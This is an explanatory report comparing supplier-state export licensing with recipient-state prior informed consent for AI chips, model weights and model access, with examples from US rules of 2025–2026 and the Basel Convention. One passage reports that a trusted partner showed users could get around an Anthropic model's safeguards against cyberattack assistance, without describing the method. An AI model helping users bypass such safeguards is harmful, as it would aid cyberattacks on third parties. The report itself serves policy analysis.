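# Exporter licensing and importer consent as ways to govern the spread of AI across borders

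## Two ways to control who receives a hazardous technology

Governments control the international movement of hazardous technologies in two main ways. Under export licensing, the supplier state, whose law applies to the producer or the product, decides who abroad may receive a technology. Under prior informed consent, the recipient state, where the technology arrives or is used, learns what a shipment contains and then decides whether to let it in. Advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, fall under export licensing, and since 2026 so have some of the models. Pesticides, hazardous waste and genetically engineered organisms fall mainly under prior informed consent.

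A single piece of equipment can come under both arrangements. Suppose a Malaysian company orders a new server with advanced AI chips for a data centre it owns near Kuala Lumpur. The seller needs a US government licence under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, put into force on 19 November 2026. The rule lists Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means passing an exported item to a user or place that the supplier state did not permit. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States could install the same server nearby without a licence, provided the seller met certain reporting requirements.

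US export law can apply to a server that has never been in the United States, because the law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November rule keeps the worldwide reach of that provision.

Some years later the company retires the server and sells it to a recycler in Belgium for its metals. The server is now waste, so it comes under the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on international shipments of hazardous and certain other wastes. Malaysia may not let the shipment start until it has confirmation that Belgium has consented in writing. Some discarded electronics could travel without this step until amendments took effect on 1 January 2025. According to the convention's secretariat, all electronic waste now needs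 consent, whether it contains hazardous amounts of substances such as lead or mercury (entry A1181 in the treaty's lists) or not (entry Y49). Both entries mention circuit boards, so the server needs consent regardless of its exact chemistry.

According to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2025), the amendments apply to every party except Canada, Israel and New Zealand, so they apply to both Malaysia and Belgium. The European Union allows imports under either entry, but its delegated regulation 2024/3229 requires prior written notification and consent. Japan also accepts waste under the treaty. It requires written consent from its Ministry of the Environment and a separate import approval under Japanese trade law, according to the ministry's *Import by Japan*.

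The server could not lawfully be shipped in the other direction. Malaysia now bans all imports of electronic waste, according to Reccessary's *Malaysia clamps down on toxic trade with total e-waste import ban*, and the Convention requires other parties to stop exporting the banned waste to a state that has notified them of such a ban.

The Basel procedure applies only if the server counts as waste, and countries define waste differently. Used equipment on its way to a repair shop may be waste in one country and an ordinary product in another. If the Malaysian company sold the server in working order to a second Malaysian company, the Basel procedure would not apply, because the server would not be discarded or leave the country. The US rule would still apply, because it covers transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it.

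### Four kinds of rule

An export licence is the supplier state's permission for a particular transfer, user or use. Importer consent, which treaties call prior informed consent, is a rule that exporters may send a listed hazard only after the recipient state has received information about it and agreed. A rule that the recipient must be notified but cannot refuse would not be importer consent.

A market-access rule is domestic law that sets conditions for selling or using a product in a country, wherever the product was made. For example, Malaysia could require every data centre on its territory to pass a security inspection before switching on new servers. As with importer consent, the recipient state sets the terms. But a consent treaty obliges the exporting state to hold the goods until the recipient answers, whereas a market-access rule puts no duty on any other state, and the recipient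 has to find violations itself.

Under double approval, a transfer needs permission from both the supplier state and the recipient state. This rule would apply to the new server if it needed Malaysia's written consent as well as the US licence, so that either government could stop it. The Basel Convention partly follows this approach, since the exporting state must wait for the recipient's consent and must also refuse a shipment if it has reason to believe that the waste will not get environmentally sound treatment. Belgium's agreement therefore does not decide the matter for Malaysia.

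For the two stages of the server's life, licence and consent compare as follows.

| | US export licence for the new server | Basel consent for the scrapped server |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US government | Belgium, and any party the waste passes through |
| What happens if nobody answers | The server may not be shipped | The waste may not be shipped, except that a transit state can waive its right to be asked, and 60 days of silence from it then count as no objection |
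| Who must supply information | The exporter, to the US government | The exporter or the producer of the waste, through the Malaysian authorities, to Belgium |
| Whose safety the rule names | US national security and foreign policy interests | Human health and the environment, wherever disposal takes place |
| Who enforces | The US government, including against foreign companies | Each party, under its own law |

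In both columns, a shipment is blocked if the government whose approval is required does not respond. Belgium can therefore keep the waste out by doing nothing. A new server, however, needs approval from the US government, and Malaysia's agreement cannot replace it.

The two systems also give information to different states. Under the Basel Convention, the importing state receives a notification with 21 headings, including the reason for the export, the planned route, the most hazardous components and the method of disposal. In export licensing, the supplier state receives an application with information about the buyer. For its new controls on data centres with Chinese customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns the companies they deal with.

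The stated purposes explain much of this. The Bureau's rule lists the harms it aims to prevent, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or coordinate cyber-espionage, and frames them as threats to the United States. The officials who read the application consider whether the server could help an adversary, while Belgian officials consider whether the server will poison anyone in Belgium. A state that controls exports for its own security has no particular reason to consult the buyer's government, but a treaty against dumping would make little sense if it did not involve the receiving country's government.

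Licensing and importer consent are enforced in more similar ways than the table suggests. The Basel secretariat can help parties identify illegal shipments and can circulate what it learns, but only the parties can punish anyone. If an exporter ships waste without consent, the exporting state must ensure that the waste is returned, normally within 30 days, or arrange proper disposal if return is impracticable. Belgium's right to refuse therefore depends heavily on Malaysia's willingness to hold the container. Importer consent lets the recipient decide, but like licensing, it leaves much of the enforcement to the exporting state. The United States also has leverage over third countries. The Bureau is considering import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, and temporary export bans for foreign persons who take part in it.

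### What crosses borders in AI

Customs officers can physically inspect a server, but AI also reaches other countries as remote access to chips, as model weights, and as access to a running model. Different people can refuse each kind of transfer.

Chips are the simplest case, because the supplier state can license them like any other goods. US rules grade them by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. Many AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same TPP (2,000 × 8 = 16,000). Regulators can therefore compare chips whose makers quote speeds at different levels of precision.

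Remote access means using chips or a model in another country over a network, with nothing shipped. With chips, a customer rents computing power in a foreign data centre, uploads its own software and data, and trains or runs a model there. For years, US export controls did not cover this. The Bureau concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not lawfully import the chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

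The November 2026 rule narrows that opening. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. About 750 chips of the kind in the example above would reach that total. The licence still applies to the chips, because renting them out involves no shipment to license. Morrison Foerster read the rule as also covering a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips have arrived.

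Remote access also makes it harder to say which state is the recipient. If a Chinese company rents the server near Kuala Lumpur, the hardware is in Malaysia but the benefit goes to China. The data-centre operator chooses its customers, Malaysia can regulate the operator, and the United States has leverage over both because it controls exports of the chips. Malaysia would decide if consent had to come from the state hosting the hardware, but if it had to come from the state receiving the computing power, the decision would fall to China, which would presumably say yes.

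Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. They are stored as a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Some developers keep their weights on machines they control. Others let anyone download them, and their models are called open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what dependence on foreign AI means for national security, describes one example, Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced this model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026 and promised to release the weights later that month.

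The developer first decides whether to publish a model's weights. A supplier state can require a licence before the weights leave, but once copies are circulating, neither the supplier nor the recipient can do much to control who receives them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a US licence category for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The United States never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the category.

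Chatbot users have access to a running model. They send a request, and the model produces an answer on the provider's machines, where the weights stay. A customer who rents chips can run any software on them, but a customer of a running model can use only that model, on the provider's terms. The provider can also cut off access at any moment. The Bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

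A supplier state can still restrict this kind of access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones and switched the models off for everyone. A recipient state has less control, because it can forbid a foreign service on its territory but cannot keep one running on its own.

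The United States and China produce the leading AI models, and most other states receive them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the two countries together account for about ninety per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems.

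## How supplier states license AI chips

Supplier states coordinate many of their export licences through informal clubs. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the club that covers computing hardware, has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia. Its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. The membership list in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not include China or any of the five countries that the US rule of November 2026 named as diversion risks (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil).

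The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on two control lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods, and each member applies them through its own law. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), these commitments are politically but not legally binding. The Arrangement's founding text (1996) makes each decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility" of the member concerned. Two members can therefore control the same machine and reach opposite decisions about the same buyer.

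Members also notify one another when they refuse certain licences. If the Netherlands turns down a buyer in a non-member country, Japan learns that the same buyer may soon try there, but it remains free to fill the order. The buyer's government receives no notice and has no vote, and it cannot join merely because its companies import a lot. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a state must produce or export arms or related goods to be admitted.

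Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to its control lists. This became a much bigger obstacle after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. WorldECR (2024), an export-control trade journal, cited an analysis which found that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave. SIPRI reports that several major proposals to add items have failed since 2022, but also that negotiations were often slow even without a Russian veto.

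Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have responded by adopting similar controls outside it. In January 2024, US and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which would mean excluding Russia or carrying on without it. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the United States expanded its controls on quantum computing and semiconductor equipment on 6 September 2024. The Netherlands expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment on 7 September, Japan followed on 8 September, and Norway introduced new controls in early October. Wassenaar still played some part, because its members had discussed quantum computers and semiconductors there before adopting national controls.

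The arrangement's own recent decisions have had little to do with AI. In December 2025 the members updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors. The chair's statement includes no change for AI chips. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

### How a US licence works

The United States began controlling AI chips on its own in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates to 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau wanted to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from using AI to plan operations, jam radar or model weapons, and it also cited mass surveillance of citizens. In 2023 it changed the technical thresholds and added more destinations.

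Suppose the Malaysian company's new server contains eight H100s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia that each have a TPP of about 15,800. A Taiwanese factory made the chips, and another company assembled the server outside the United States. Under the current rules, the seller must first work out whether US law applies.

American export controls apply to chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. An item falls under this rule if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that depends on equipment made with such technology or software. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American design software or machinery, so the rule covers most advanced AI chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security used further rules of this type to limit some countries' ability to make advanced chips. It also placed controls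 on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

When a chip designer without US approval orders an advanced logic chip, the factory must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless specified evidence shows otherwise. Without this presumption, a Chinese designer could order an AI processor from a foreign factory and describe it as something else. The November 2026 rule leaves factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

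The next step is to classify the product under the US control list, which uses the code 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Such products have additional codes if they also appear elsewhere on the list. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the highest category, as do some less powerful chips with enough performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

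The seller then checks the destination. The United States sorts countries into groups and requires a licence to export these chips to many countries that raise national security or missile concerns, to Macau, and to countries under a US arms embargo (group D:5, which includes China). Since 19 November 2026 it has also required a licence for Malaysia and the other four countries. France is on none of these lists, so an ordinary French buyer's location does not trigger the licence requirement.

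The buyer's ownership can also trigger a licence requirement. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a licence for advanced chips even when it operates elsewhere. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris therefore needs a licence, while a French company there does not. The seller must also check whether the United States has put the buyer on its list of restricted entities.

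The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. The November 2026 control on data centres with Chinese customers applies if the seller has "knowledge" of that use at the time of the sale. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking. US law ordinarily exempts a foreign product built with these chips if its share of American content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster note that sellers cannot rely on this exemption for the data-centre control.

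If a sale needs a licence under any of these tests, the seller applies to the Bureau, which decides together with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials start without that presumption, but the applicant still has no right to a licence. Approvals usually come with conditions, such as security measures at the site, limits on who may use the chips, or reports to the US government.

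Some buyers can go through most of this scrutiny in advance. In October 2024 the Bureau opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by a trade law firm, explains that exporters can ship to an approved data centre under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each order. In return, the data centre must meet strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity.

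The Malaysian government has no formal role in any of these steps, although its officials might help the company prepare its application or lobby Washington for it.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

By late 2024 the controls covered China and some other countries, while buyers in much of the world could order AI chips without a licence. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, would have required a licence for exports to every destination. Exceptions and quotas would have let most ordinary trade continue.

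The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the worldwide requirement partly by citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. It argued that any export of advanced models or chips carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country with good controls. But it also accepted two reasons for exporting. People outside the United States would find uses for AI that American companies would miss, and American developers might need to build large data centres abroad to stay ahead.

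The rule sorted countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies could obtain chips with few restrictions. D:5 countries and Macau faced routine refusal. All other countries fell in between, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as close partners such as Poland and Switzerland.

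Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP on ordinary licensed purchases from 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Bureau would generally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. All buyers in a country shared the cap, so one large data centre could leave too little for a university or start-up that applied later.

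A White House fact sheet issued with the rule described three main ways around the cap, using numbers of chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Companies could apply for approval of their data centres. An approved company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country of the middle group. An approved company from the middle group could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Finally, a government could double its country's cap to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, technology security and energy policy with those of the United States.

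This last provision gave recipient governments a formal role, which they do not have in an ordinary licence application, but it fell far short of importer consent. A government could improve its country's terms by accepting American conditions, but it gained no power to refuse a shipment. An approved foreign company could build in a country whose government had not accepted those conditions, as long as that country's planning and investment laws allowed it.

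The rule also required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open ones, since anyone could already download something as good. The Bureau of Industry and Security focused on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Researchers often publish a model's design, or competitors can work it out, but producing new weights means paying for the training again.

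A country that had reached its cap of 790 million TPP could have trained a model large enough to fall under the weight control, provided that one developer had the use of all the chips. At 16-bit precision, the cap amounts to about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second (790 million ÷ 16, in trillions). At full speed, the chips would reach the weight control's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of full speed, so they would need about two months.

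### From non-enforcement to a new rule

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On 13 May, the Department of Commerce, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Industry and US partners and allies had protested in the preceding months, according to Morrison Foerster. But the Department did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

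Meanwhile the administration relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The H200 is a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

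The applicant must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, so if American customers have received 400,000 of a chip, Chinese buyers may receive up to 200,000. These conditions give American buyers priority, but the Bureau also presents them as a security measure meant to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking that of the United States.

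A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial ties to anyone involved in the sale must also test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated. The Chinese buyer must check its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network. The application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

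The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, but direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so the chips have to enter the United States first to qualify. The policy also doesn't help Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese cloud company can now get case-by-case review for H200s at a data centre in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Johor, Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. Besides keeping computing power from Chinese companies, Washington may also want to know where the chips are and to discourage purchases through third countries. A US licence doesn't guarantee a sale, since China has itself refused some American chips.

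The Department of Commerce withdrew a draft of new chip export rules in March 2026, so the diffusion rule still had no replacement. On 12 May, in response to a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled that the Department's 2025 promise not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, it could not take effect until Congress had received it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office reasoned that an agency may decline to pursue particular cases, but the Department had in effect suspended the rule by telling its staff not to enforce it against anyone.

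The Commerce Department had announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but it had not sent that announcement to Congress, so the rule was still legally in force. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case for a violation. The risk was probably small for companies that had relied on the announcement, but a later administration could in principle have enforced the rule against them.

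When the Department stopped enforcing the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, some exporters asked whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia still needed a licence, because the rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies into the same part of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated on 31 May that it did, and always had. It also allowed bona fide data centres to continue using chips they already had until further notice.

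### The rule of November 2026

The further notice came less than six months later, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the timing of a security measure depended partly on trade diplomacy, as can happen whenever one government controls the licence.

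The Commerce Department issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. The rule ended the control on weights and formally removed the country caps and most other parts of the diffusion rule. But by then the United States had begun to license access to some AI models in other ways.

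The new rule replaces three groups covering the whole world with a short list of countries and a worldwide control on certain data centres. Poland and Switzerland, which would have had caps under the diffusion rule, are not on the list. The five listed countries, including Malaysia, have no fixed national limit, so buyers there cannot tell in advance how many chips the United States will allow. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

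The data-centre control's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. The control therefore applies well below the size a data centre would need to train a leading model for a Chinese customer in a reasonable time.

According to the Morrison Foerster briefing, "linked data centers", which are networked to share work as a single unit, count together toward the threshold. A customer therefore could not stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of several linked sites. Training one large model across several sites would probably require such links. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can answer users' requests independently. The control therefore looks stronger against training than against the use of an existing model.

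Suppose an operator in France buys 5,000 chips for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator did not need a licence to buy the chips, but the rental means it now needs one. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future exports because the United States cannot easily take back chips that are already abroad, but it can refuse to let the operator buy the next generation.

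Applications under this control are reviewed case by case, so serving Chinese customers is not forbidden outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or posts people see in online shops and on social media, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to large Chinese internet companies, many of which run such systems in South-East Asia. It may also be hard to police, since chips used to run a recommender system can later be used to train a language model.

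Parts of the rule may face legal challenge. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's statements on whether earlier data-centre deployments for Chinese customers were legal "significant but contestable". The Bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing had given operators good reason to think such business was allowed.

Congress may tighten the controls further. ABC News reported that the House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual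 defence bill.

### How the five listed countries responded

No government on the new list is known to have claimed a right to approve or refuse the arrangement. Singapore mostly defended its reputation. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that a government spokesperson said Singapore did not condone companies using their links with it to get around other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details with US officials and asking affected companies what the rule would mean for them.

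Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a hub for re-exporting US goods to China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry. Its officials had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in the year as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang reported no response from Brazil, the only one of the five countries outside South-East Asia.

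Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani still told data-centre operators on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that they should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). By then, his ministry was checking with customs officials whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia, and whether they had done so lawfully.

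According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. He would not accept the same restriction on companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The condition he described does not quite match the November rule, which mainly concerns chips going into Malaysia, so he may have been referring to a wider trade negotiation.

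Anwar had raised the matter with Trump at a summit in Manila. He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries. He said that if China imposed similar conditions on its own companies, that would be a matter for those companies, not the Malaysian government.

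## How supplier states began to license AI models

Until June 2026, US export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to block access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic now needed an export licence to give any of them access to either model.

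Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order covered only foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A partner that both the government and Anthropic trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around the safeguards meant to stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the company refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

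Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

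Some observers suspected another motive. The US defence department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence, outsiders could not judge whether it had good reason to single out Anthropic.

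In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government on the risks, and he allowed it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. A second letter on 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of both models. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

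### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act lets the department privately inform a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The letter binds the company at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation.

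The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, and public rules sometimes followed. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

The letter also came without published criteria. A chip seller can calculate whether a product exceeds a TPP of 4,800, but an AI developer could not work out how serious a weakness would prompt a letter, or what would persuade the department to withdraw it. There is also some doubt about whether the department's power extends to this case. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the "cyber weapon" Sacks spoke of may not fall within that description.

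The larger dispute is over what counts as an "export". Suppose the engineer in Kuala Lumpur sends Fable a program and gets back a list of faults in the code. The request and the answer cross a border, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein considered what the department might have been controlling.

Weights fit export law best, because a company can send them abroad like any other technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights would not have affected them. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in a company's American offices as an export to that person's own country (a "deemed export"). Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

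The department could also have treated dangerous answers as exports. US regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably covers instructions for a cyberattack. But most answers are harmless, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have had to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also objected that an answer does not exist until the model produces it, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access alone is not a release.

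On the broadest view, any use of the running model is an export. This reading matches Anthropic's description of the order but is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's long-standing position that foreigners may use software on a US server if they cannot download it.

The Harvard Law Review essay also discussed whether the department could have put the models on its control list. It called this unlikely because the suitable entry came from the diffusion rule, which it treated as rescinded in May 2025. The entry was still in the regulations in June, but it would have been of little use because it controlled closed weights, not the use of a model over a network.

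The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the House's belief that it needed such a bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such access. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. The Senate is not known to have passed the act, and ABC News still described it in November as a bill that had cleared the House. If it became law, the Commerce Department would probably still have to bring AI models under control separately, because the November chip rule removed the list entry for weights.

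Anthropic complied with the June order, and the government withdrew it after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on these questions. The department could therefore send another such letter, and the developer that received it would have to decide overnight whether to obey.

### Review before release

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI, earlier in June. It provided for a "voluntary framework" for government review of the most capable models, and for a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about software vulnerabilities. A separate Just Security article noted that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. It argued that the president would need statutory authority to require licenses, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to do so without it.

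Within weeks the government was nonetheless influencing who could use new models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, described the first recipients as a small set of US companies. If so, foreign customers had to wait, although no export order to OpenAI has been made public.

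CNBC reported in July that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen early users themselves, through programmes that gave selected partners their strongest models for cybersecurity work. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

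Both accounts could be true, because the government can avoid issuing formal approvals and still tell a company which customers it would prefer. After June, every American developer knew that the Commerce Department was willing to shut off a model in an evening. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the executive order had in practice made preapproval compulsory. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached much the same conclusion and called the framework voluntary "in name only".

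The administration finished the framework in August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that, under the executive order, the government asks companies for previews of powerful models before they release them to the public. The framework stayed secret. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. Large developers had read the rules in a preview of the framework, but the administration had largely left out open-source developers.

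Those developers may have had less at stake, because the review does not cover open-weight models, according to *Open-Weight Models Fall Outside the Review* (2026) in the Japanese trade publication Cloud Watch. Cloud Watch called this a strange place to draw the line. The exclusion is awkward for security because a developer can withdraw a closed model or change its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

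On 13 October, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

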